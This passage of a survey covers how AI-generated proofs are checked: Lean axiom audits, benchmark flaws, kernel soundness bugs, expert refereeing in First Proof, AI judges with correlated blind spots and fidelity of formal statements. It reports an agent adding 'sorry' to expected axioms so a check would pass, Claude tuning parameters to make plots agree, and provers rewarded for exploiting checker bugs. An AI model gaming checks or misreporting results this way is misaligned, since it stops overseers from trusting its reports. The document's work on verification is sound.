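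A successful build is therefore poor evidence that a proof is finished. *SorryDB* (2026), which tests AI provers on gaps in real Lean projects, also requires that exactly one `sorry` has disappeared and that the goals of the others have not changed.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which is a more reliable way to catch unfinished proofs than searching the text for the word "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets users treat equivalent objects as equal (as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction), and the third picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty. *AXLE* (2026), a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, rejects a proof that uses any other axiom.

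The choice between these tests can change an AI system's score considerably. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested three AI provers on four benchmarks. It first counted every proof that compiled and contained no visible `sorry`, then ran `#print axioms` on each of them. Two of the provers had no hidden gaps. Some proofs from the third, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, depended on `sorryAx`, and all of these were on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate competition. The counts below are out of 659 problems. The tree search breaks a problem into smaller goals and spends more attempts on the promising ones.

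| Method | Attempts per problem | Passed build and text scan | Left after the axiom audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

When the model generated whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five remained after the audit. The audit also removed 19 of the 44 solutions that the tree search found at its larger budget. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the search may have produced more examples of a fault the model was already prone to. They do not claim that the search itself was the cause.

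The fault involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. It sometimes left `sorryAx` in the proof without the usual warning. DeepSeek's developers had already documented the pattern, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Lean 4.20.0 fixed the underlying bug. Vamshi and Yang used the earlier version 4.15.0. Jiang and colleagues cite Vamshi and Yang's audit as evidence that compiling a proof and scanning its text is not enough.

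An axiom list does not show unproved claims that an author has turned into hypotheses of the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), which reports on an AI-assisted formalisation of a result in quantum computing, openly makes one classical premise a hypothesis and notes that people have to look for such assumptions by other means.

The same project shows why an AI agent should not be able to edit its own tests. One agent had left a `sorry` in a proof, so the automatic axiom check was failing. To make the check pass, the agent added `sorry` to the list of expected axioms. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later.

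*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that `#print axioms` sometimes misses axioms reached through imported data types. For that project, a separate program traced the dependencies of all 102,116 constants in the library and found only the three standard axioms.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Developers use benchmarks to train and compare AI provers, so one faulty statement can affect many published scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other groups had corrected several of these or adapted them for newer software, so the audit covered 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in total.

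The audit used programs that search for risky patterns. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2/0 and 2 − 3 are both 0. If a statement divides by x without ruling out x = 0, it may mean something its author did not intend. The program that checks for such divisions first tries to prove that x cannot be zero and raises a flag only if it fails. The programs raised 4,833 flags, including 1,518 for possible division by zero and 796 for subtraction of natural numbers.

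A flag is a reason to check a statement, but many flagged statements are fine. The condition that x is not zero may be present in a form the program doesn't detect, such as in the type of x. When a language model reread the flagged ProverBench statements in context, it dismissed 35 per cent of the flags.

The 398 defects that Jiang and colleagues cite are the flags that the programs backed with machine-checkable evidence. They include vacuous theorems, 79 counterexamples (specific values that make a supposed theorem false), and 199 uses of an axiom or `sorry`, all in ProverBench.

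Neither number is a defect rate. The audit counted each version of a benchmark separately, so the same fault can appear several times. For example, two of the miniF2F versions each had 74 flags, none confirmed. The programs also cannot detect most mistranslations, so an unflagged statement may still be wrong.

Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with confirmed faults, and neither solved any because the statements were unprovable. After the team corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, many of the faulty statements were weaker than the original problems and so easier to prove, and provers scored lower on a corrected edition.

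The audit also led to a recommendation that benchmark developers state problems in Lean with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Developers usually put `sorry` where the proof should be, which lets a prover cite the unproved statement as if it were a known theorem. The `proof_wanted` keyword records a statement without making it available for use.

### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's developers repaired the kernel twice within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a file) could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

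The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

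Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to their postmortem, which is quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check certain parameters that a data type takes but never uses. Nanoda did check them, but it had an unrelated bug, which users could avoid by installing a version released a week earlier. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Lean's release notes confirm that Comparator alone would not have prevented the error and advise anyone checking potentially malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date.

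A third checker, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), also had the kernel bug. It is written in Lean itself, partly so that people can prove theorems about how the checker works. Its code for handling data types was ported from the official kernel and lacked the same check. Agreement between two kernels is much better evidence if their developers wrote them separately.

Even separately written kernels protect less against an adversary than against accidents. Two unrelated bugs are unlikely to affect the same proof if it was written in good faith, but an AI system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its output has an incentive to find a file that exploits both. According to the postmortem, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

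The release notes for the August version of Lean list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fix for a possible problem. Two of the five bugs affected users of Comparator who did not also run an external checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string. This bug was enough to make blue ticks appear beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean 4.33.1.

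Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. Lean accepted the Collatz proof only because a metaprogram sent a declaration straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the error. A mathematician writing a normal script is very unlikely to do this by accident.

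Still, repairs to the software give people a reason to recheck old proofs. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proved all 672 problems in the current edition of PutnamBench under Lean 4.27.0, which predates the July fixes. After the benchmark moved to version 4.33.1 in September, all 672 proofs passed a recheck. That version includes the kernel repairs but not the fix for the bug Trail of Bits found.

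Rechecking a proof also now takes little computing time. The Lean Kernel Arena, the Lean project's website for testing proof checkers against one another, listed 36 checkers in November 2026, some of them variants of the same program. The tests include 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, while several other checkers accepted at least one. The fastest checker checked all of Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, while the official kernel took 34 minutes.

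Rechecking a proof with the same kernel is a weaker test. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* explains that this can catch a tactic that bypassed the kernel the first time, but not a bug in the kernel itself.

### What "formally verified" covers

Many papers come with Lean files that cover only part of the argument. Suppose a paper derives its main theorem from ten lemmas, and the files contain proofs of nine. The kernel may have checked all nine, but if the tenth lemma is false, the paper has not proved its theorem. The files could also include a proof of the main theorem that takes the tenth lemma as a hypothesis. The axiom list would not show this assumption, and the kernel would have certified only that the theorem holds if the lemma does.

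*KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, is designed to expose such conditions. Its auditing script identifies which hypotheses each proof actually uses, since some may be left over from an earlier draft. The final report lists the outside results the theorem still depends on.

Jiang and colleagues describe several recent results that are only partly formalized. For the OpenAI manuscript on the zeros of L-functions, the Lean code covers the main bound but not the applications later in the paper. In a series of papers on a probability problem, a Lean proof covers only a special case, while the stronger statement rests on a later written proof.

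Some projects already state clearly what they checked. *A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026) reports compilation, an axiom audit and a scan of the source files as three separate checks. It also states that readers have to trust the kernel and the imported definitions, and that AI systems, not independent people, reviewed what the formal statements mean.

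Anthropic took a similar approach when its AI agents formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days. According to Jiang and colleagues, the project's public files report a successful build, an axiom audit and a second check with nanoda. The files also document four patches that nanoda needed for this check, none of which changed its typing rules.

A paper can give readers most of this information in two sentences such as these: "Lean 4.35.0 and the current version of nanoda accept our proof of Theorem 1.2, as stated in Main.lean, using only the three standard axioms. We have not formalised Sections 5 and 6."

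## Checking a proof with expert readers and AI judges

Most mathematical papers come without a Lean file, so experts usually check the proofs by reading them. Since February 2026, the organisers of the First Proof project have collected research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, given them to AI systems, and had experts judge the answers. The referee reports from the project's second round are a good record of what expert readers catch and how much work it takes.

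### What a referee does

Referees seldom give every line equal attention. Many start with the step that makes the theorem hard, because a proof that covers that step in one sentence is probably incomplete. They also check that each cited theorem implies what the author needs, and they test the claims on simple cases.

Expert readers find some errors quickly. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI solution whose first page stated two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. A referee considered scaling both boxes by a factor of c. The left side of each inequality then grows by a factor of c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. Whichever side is supposed to be bigger, a very large or very small c will break the inequality, so both were false.

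Another solution to the same problem deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially the problem itself. All three referees noticed this, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the deduction.

A third error occurred in a problem that asked whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. One solution cited a known result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total probability zero. For example, a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 1/2, even though 1/2 is a possible value. Ruling out the exceptions was the hard part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues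 note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this mistake.

The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in great detail and rushed the difficult ones. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another spent pages on easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph about standard arguments, citing important but irrelevant works. People usually give more detail on the harder parts of a proof, so a referee can use the amount of detail to find them, but in these solutions it was misleading. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* adds that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, so a referee can't safely skip the tedious parts either.

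Correct proofs can also be slow to read. One referee called a solution essentially flawless but found its arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that checking it line by line was quite difficult. First Proof's second batch gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. Thirty referees met for two days to read 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each, with two or three referees per solution. That makes about 100 readings in 60 person-days, or at most about 20 pages per person per day. At that speed, one person would need 57 working days to read OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory. It would probably take longer, because First Proof's referees could stop once they found a fatal error.

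Referees also have to decide how serious an error is. Abouzaid and colleagues told theirs to request only minor revisions if they were so confident a specialist could fix the gap that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise, they were to request major revisions or reject the solution. This test is useful outside First Proof too, because it separates a gap that any competent reader could fill from one that hides a missing idea.

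### The first batch and the dispute over human help

The first batch was an informal experiment. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten lemmas, small theorems they had proved on the way to larger results. According to *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026), they uploaded their own encrypted proofs and gave everyone about a week to find other proofs before the encryption ended on 13 February. None of the human proofs was longer than five pages.

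The organisers had already tried the best public models. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that these models confidently produced proofs of all ten lemmas, but expert reviewers accepted only two. During the test week, amateurs and professionals who combined several public models produced one more valid proof.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much better, using systems the public could not inspect. Scientific American reported five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Google's agent Aletheia, though experts were divided over one of the six. Each system solved several problems that the other did not, and together they solved perhaps eight, at least partially. These totals came from informal discussion among mathematicians because nobody had arranged formal grading. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that at least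 six of its proofs were likely to be correct, but mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of them. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

The bigger dispute was over who had done the work. The rules did not allow people to contribute mathematical ideas. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that staff passed proofs back and forth between the internal model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and that for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. They also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules. Google said that Aletheia had worked with no human intervention, but outsiders had no way to confirm this in the first batch.

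A correct proof is still correct if humans helped produce it. But a mathematician who picks the best of several attempts is acting as a judge, probably a good one, so the published proofs will look better than the system's typical output. OpenAI did not hide this, and Pachocki conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The organisers responded by taking control of the testing.

### The second batch

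In the second batch, First Proof ran every system itself, from 28 May to 1 June 2026. Each system had to use publicly available models. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them, with no further human contact. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names so that referees didn't know which system had written them. Referees could ask one another only for clarification. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. Solutions with correct mathematics passed even if their writing or citations were poor.

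The organisers also used AI models to screen the problems. They discarded one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper that nearly settled it. The screening models solved none of the remaining ten. The problems were therefore chosen partly because slightly weaker systems had failed on them, so the pass rates below are weak evidence of how systems would perform on an average lemma.

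The third batch, in October, used similar rules. In the table, a harness is software that calls one or more models many times and checks their work. The table's information on the third batch's base models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| Batch | System | Main base model | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil (harness) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 |
| Second | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
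| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| Second | Momus (harness) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| Third | ProofCouncil (harness) | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| Third | MerLean (harness) | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 10 |
| Third | Siege (harness) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with 5 not submitted |
| Third | Humanize (harness) | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

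The success rate for the second batch can reasonably be calculated in several ways. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, which is the better guide to what the systems could do collectively. But only 17 of the 39 submitted solutions passed. That figure is more relevant to a referee, who would have received 22 solutions with serious faults along with the 17 good ones.

ProofCouncil's score depends on how one treats the sixth problem, for which it submitted no solution because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. This is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best model with "six or seven" problems. Momus's score may also be too low, since its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted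 at least four of its calls.

ProofCouncil's solution to the problem about the random process was the best. It took a different approach from the mathematicians who set the problem and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than they did. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Every system failed on Guth's problem about boxes.

### The third batch

In October, First Proof (2026) asked 30 reviewers to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. An unanswered problem scored zero. The negative scores were meant to discourage systems from submitting proofs that were probably wrong. In earlier batches, such proofs carried no penalty and created a lot of work for the referees.

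*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, supplied by Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems, more than any other system, and was right on three of the other five. Declining saved the referees from reading up to five wrong proofs, but 40% of the proofs Siege submitted were wrong, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out doubtful answers helps only if the system can identify them.

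Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil produced the most correct solutions, nine, but it got full marks for exposition on only four, and a third of its solutions had a negative average exposition score. Reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

The two top scores rose by about two problems between June and October, but the third batch also used new problems, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and was scored differently. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate. The longer page limit should, if anything, have made the problems harder, so the progress is probably real, but the tests don't show how large it was.

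All these results depend on the referees' verdicts being correct. Those verdicts are the best available evidence, but First Proof has no independent check on them, and the referees did not always agree. They debated whether to reject one solution in the second batch or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, but came up with only some ideas.

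### What AI judges measure

Thirty experts can't meet for every batch of AI proofs, so developers increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that grade proofs or look for errors in them. Some systems that write proofs also include a judge. In a generate-then-verify loop, one model drafts a proof and a second lists its faults. The first model then revises the draft or starts again, and this repeats until the second model accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

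The term "AI judge" covers different kinds of checks. *Continual Graph Memory* tested its own system on First Proof's third batch and used a second language model to compare the results with the published answers. The paper states that these grades compare statements and are not reviews of the proofs. Such a judge would have passed the solution that confused "everywhere" with "almost everywhere", because the solution's conclusion was correct. It would also pass a random guess on a yes-or-no question half the time.

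Judges that do read the proof may still disagree about it. Suppose three judge models score the mathematical rigour of the same system's proofs out of 100 and give it 70, 35 and 20. A reader who saw only one score might think the proofs were fairly good or nearly worthless, depending on which score it was. The three judges might still be useful for comparing systems if they all rank the systems in the same order, but none of the scores could serve as an absolute measure of rigour.

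A score also depends on what developers ask the judge to reward. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for research in applied mathematics, including a reviewing agent that scores proofs from 0 to 100. Under the agent's instructions, a single fatal gap may invalidate a proof, but a proof can also earn up to 10 points for academic formatting, such as clearly labelled lemmas, even though formatting is almost no evidence that a proof is valid.

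Developers can test a judge on proofs that experts have already marked, but the overall rate of agreement can be very misleading. A judge that approves everything would agree with First Proof's verdicts on nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions in the third batch, and on none of Humanize's. The useful figures are the share of wrong proofs the judge accepts and the share of correct proofs it rejects. Both need to come from proofs like those it will check in use, because a judge that catches school-level algebra mistakes may still miss a false citation in a research paper.

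### Two judges with the same blind spots

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors.

Suppose each judge misses 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But judges built on similar models, or trained on similar text, will probably find the same errors hard to see. A correlation, written ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same errors. When both judges have the same miss rate p, the share of errors that both miss is

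p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent, three times the rate for independent judges. Out of 100 errors, the first judge misses 20. An independent second judge would catch 16 of those, but a correlated one would catch 8.

The difference matters a lot in a generate-then-verify loop, where most drafts may be wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, 100 correct and 900 with one error each, and the judges never reject a correct proof.

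| Check | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 180 | 36% |
| Two independent judges | 36 | 74% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.5 | 108 | 48% |

When the judges' mistakes are correlated, a proof that has passed both checks is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Adding more judges of the same type may not help much. If every available model misses the same 10 per cent of errors, adding judges can't bring the miss rate below 10 per cent.

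A real loop can do worse than the table suggests because the model revises its drafts to satisfy the judge and may hide a flaw instead of repairing it. This is called reviewer-pleasing bias.

First Proof offers some indirect evidence about whether extra checking helps. In the second batch, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used the same base model and solved the same five problems, although the harness cost $4,799 to run and the single model $117. ProofCouncil used mainly GPT-5.5 Pro but also called models from Google and Anthropic, and it solved two problems that neither of the others did. In the third batch, MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. These results fit the idea that a model adds little by checking its own work and that a different model can add more. They don't prove it, since the harnesses also differ in how they search for proofs, and a difference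 of a few problems could be luck.

Combining verdicts also requires records that distinguish rejections from technical errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for proofs together, describes a false proof reviewed by a panel of three judges. The Gemini and GPT judges found real faults. The Claude judge returned only a technical error, which the system stored as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. The proof deserved rejection anyway, but under the same rule a dropped connection could count against a correct proof, and anyone who used the records to estimate how often the judges agree would get the wrong answer.

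Human referees can share blind spots too, particularly if they trained in the same field or talked to one another before deciding. First Proof's instruction that referees make their own judgements helps keep their errors independent. The most useful second check is often a different type from the first. For example, one reader can look up every citation while another tests special cases, and a numerical calculation may expose an error that both missed.

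### Supervising a paper as it is written

Experts can also check an AI system's work before the manuscript is finished. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz did this while supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation, which he described in a 2026 guest post for Anthropic. He gave only written instructions and didn't edit any files himself. The paper took about two weeks and more than a hundred drafts, and Schwartz estimated that a similar project would normally take about a year.

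Claude worked fast and kept working through corrections, but Schwartz found that he could not accept its reports of success without checking them. At one stage it adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for why they disagreed. Claude also got a central formula in the paper wrong because it had carried the formula over from a different physical system. Schwartz concluded that checking the work required expertise in the subject.

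These errors would have been harder to catch in the final paper. A reader who sees two curves agree has no reason to suspect that somebody adjusted one of them, while a supervisor can ask how the agreement came about. But Schwartz's account is one expert's experience with one paper, and the supervision took him many hours. A supervisor who has steered a project for weeks may also become attached to its result, so the paper still needs readers who had no part in the work.

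### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

OpenAI invited David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form an independent committee to review the Yang–Mills result it announced on 26 October. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), he recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Only the committee received the 1,147-page proof. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written proof to 9 September and the end of the Lean formalisation to 16 October.

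The committee later explained that the claim was important, unexpected and unsolicited, and that its members felt responsible for checking it before distributing it. This reasoning has some merit, because OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts the day after its release earlier in October, and a false proof of this length could waste months of many physicists' time. The committee also compared its role to that of moderators who screen submissions to the preprint server arXiv.

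The comparison overlooks that moderators hold back the whole paper, including its title, while OpenAI had already announced its result publicly. Readers could repeat the claim but had no way to challenge it. A commenter on Woit's blog compared this to publishing extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers.

The day before the announcement, AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, had advised against choosing experts in advance. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists its three reasons: some researchers get access before others, the company gains credibility from the experts' reputations, and the selection may be biased. AGMAI later called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material.

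OpenAI had also shown that experts can review a proof while it is public. On the same day, it announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logical problems. It published the manuscript and its Lean proof while a group that included two of the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis examined them. The group said that its participation did not certify the result, and one member, Ryan Williams, said he was unpaid and had signed no confidentiality agreement. Withholding the Yang–Mills proof would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had also withheld the announcement.

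On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that Yang–Mills theory exists in the required sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members reached this verdict by checking that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but withheld the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand". So the five physicists relied on the software for the proof's validity and had not refereed the 1,147 pages in the way First Proof's referees read their 12.

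Woit disputes the implication in OpenAI's announcement that the result settles the existence half of the Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak existence". A weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but establishes too little about that limit. The description accepts such a proof only if the author also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap, which means that the theory has no massless particles. OpenAI's proof does not establish a mass gap. The Economist's article in Mint quotes Witten calling the proof a "very important milestone", which is compatible with Woit's objection because a valid and important theorem can still fall short of the conditions for a prize. Jaffe is also a member of the committee, so the committee was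 well placed to address the objection.

About a month after the announcement, the committee released the written material and acknowledged the controversy over its decision. By then the secrecy had little purpose, because other groups had begun using AI agents to reconstruct explanations from the Lean code within hours of the code's release. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, and a theory that OpenAI had presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit, a harsh critic of the whole project, rejects that description because the theory has no Higgs field. He also calls the committee's assessments of both parts highly incomplete.

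## Whether the formal proof matches the problem and the written argument

The five physicists who vouched for OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem compared its Lean statement with the problem, but they did not claim to understand the written proof. Checking the statement and checking the written proof are separate tasks. If the Lean statement differs from the problem, the kernel has accepted a proof of a different theorem. If it matches, the intended theorem is true, but the accompanying paper may use a different argument or contain mistakes that are not in the Lean proof.

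### How a statement changes meaning in Lean

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, which is why 2/0 and, in the natural numbers, 2 − 3 both come out as 0. Experienced users work around these conventions, but a translator who overlooks them can write a statement that looks right and means something else. All three statements below have proofs that Lean accepts:

```
theorem sub_example (n : ℕ) : n - 10 ≥ 0
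theorem div_example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
theorem vac_example (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) (h' : Even n) : n = 7
```

ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ℝ for the real numbers, and ∃ for "there exists". A reader would take `sub_example` to mean that n − 10 is never negative. That is false for n = 3, but Lean defines 3 − 10 as 0 for natural numbers. The equation in `div_example` has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 solves it. The last statement is vacuous because no integer is both odd and even, so it could be proved with any conclusion, including the Riemann hypothesis.

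Contradictory hypotheses can be hard to spot. Suppose a translator writes that a, b and c are three different positive whole numbers whose product is 4. Each condition looks harmless, but no such numbers exist, because the only ways to get 4 are 1 × 1 × 4 and 1 × 2 × 2, and both repeat a number.

A mistake in stating a problem is more dangerous when it makes the problem easier than when it makes it unprovable. When the prover gets stuck, somebody tends to ask why and notice the mistake, but a successful proof gives less reason to look. If a lab tries a prover on hundreds of open problems, the ones made easier by a mistake are likely to be among the first proved. An unexpectedly short proof of an old problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

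### An Erdős problem with an easy version

In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of a version of Erdős problem 124. The problem concerns sums of powers of a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. The one condition on the bases d is that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

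In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured that if the bases have no common factor, such sums reach every sufficiently large number even if they leave out the power d⁰ = 1 and more of the small powers. Aristotle proved a version that allows 1 as a power of every base. This version can be proved in a paragraph.

List all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Suppose sums of the entries so far give every whole number up to their total, S. If the next entry M is at most S + 1, then adding M to those sums extends the range to S + M without a gap. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of d that are smaller than M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so adding these amounts for all the bases shows that S is at least M − 1. So M is always at most S + 1, and the sums reach every positive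 whole number.

Without the 1s, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 guarantees only that S is at least M − 4. This bound may leave gaps, so proving the 1996 conjecture requires a different idea.

Lean correctly accepted Aristotle's proof. The easier version of the problem came from Erdős's later papers, which omitted the extra conditions, rather than from the Lean code. It isn't clear which version he intended. The formal statement matched one published version but was much weaker than another. Anyone comparing a formal statement with "the problem" therefore has to decide which version counts, and for old problems this can take historical knowledge. A headline that an AI system had solved problem 124 would mislead a reader who knew only the 1996 conjecture.

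### Tests of fidelity and what they miss

The most direct test is to have someone read the informal and formal statements and judge whether they mean the same thing. The reader has to look up every definition in the formal version, which takes time, so developers often give the job to an AI judge. Jiang and colleagues discuss FormalAlign, a trained model that scores how well an informal and a formal statement agree. They conclude that such a score may reduce reviewers' work but does not establish that the statements are equivalent.

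A large project by Meta shows how badly AI judges can do. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, could not find a single one without a fatal error. If McCarthy was right, the AI judges approved mistranslations throughout that book. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that in the algebraic geometry material the system had succeeded on what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. These were volunteers' checks of individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26.

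Another test is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation also has to be faithful. The error in `sub_example` could go undetected, for example, because a model would probably translate the statement as "n minus 10 is at least zero", which may match the original text.

If a trusted formal version of the problem already exists, a prover can test a new version against it by trying to derive each from the other. This needs no judge, and it catches slips that a reader would miss. But it works poorly for theorems that already have proofs. Bastounis and colleagues compare the statement that there are infinitely many odd numbers with the statement that there are infinitely many primes. The two mean different things, but both are provable, so a prover can derive either one from the other by ignoring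 the premise and proving the conclusion. A tester can prevent this by allowing only simple steps, but then some equivalent statements will fail the test.

The test is more informative for open problems, because a prover that cannot solve the problem has to use the premise. Checking a claimed solution also requires showing only that the formal theorem implies the intended one, so the formal theorem can be stronger.

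Testers can also use negative controls, which are statements they know to be false or meaningless. For example, they could ask a system to translate "n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every whole number n", which is false because n = 2 gives 6. A faithful translation can't be proved, so if Lean accepts a proof of the system's version, the system must have changed the meaning, perhaps by adding the assumption that n is odd. This test needs neither a judge nor a trusted formal version, and it detects a tendency to change a statement's meaning, which matters a great deal in a system rewarded for code that compiles.

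Negative controls measure how often a system turns false statements into true ones, but not whether it translated a particular true statement faithfully. A system could translate "a multiple of 24" as "a multiple of 12", which makes the theorem weaker but still true, so the mistranslation wouldn't be apparent. The controls also count it as a pass when a system turns a false statement into a different false statement.

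None of these tests replaces settling the formal statement in advance, which Comparator requires. In a Lean community discussion (December 2025), Jason Rute recommended writing the trusted files Comparator needs, called challenge files, for many open problems.

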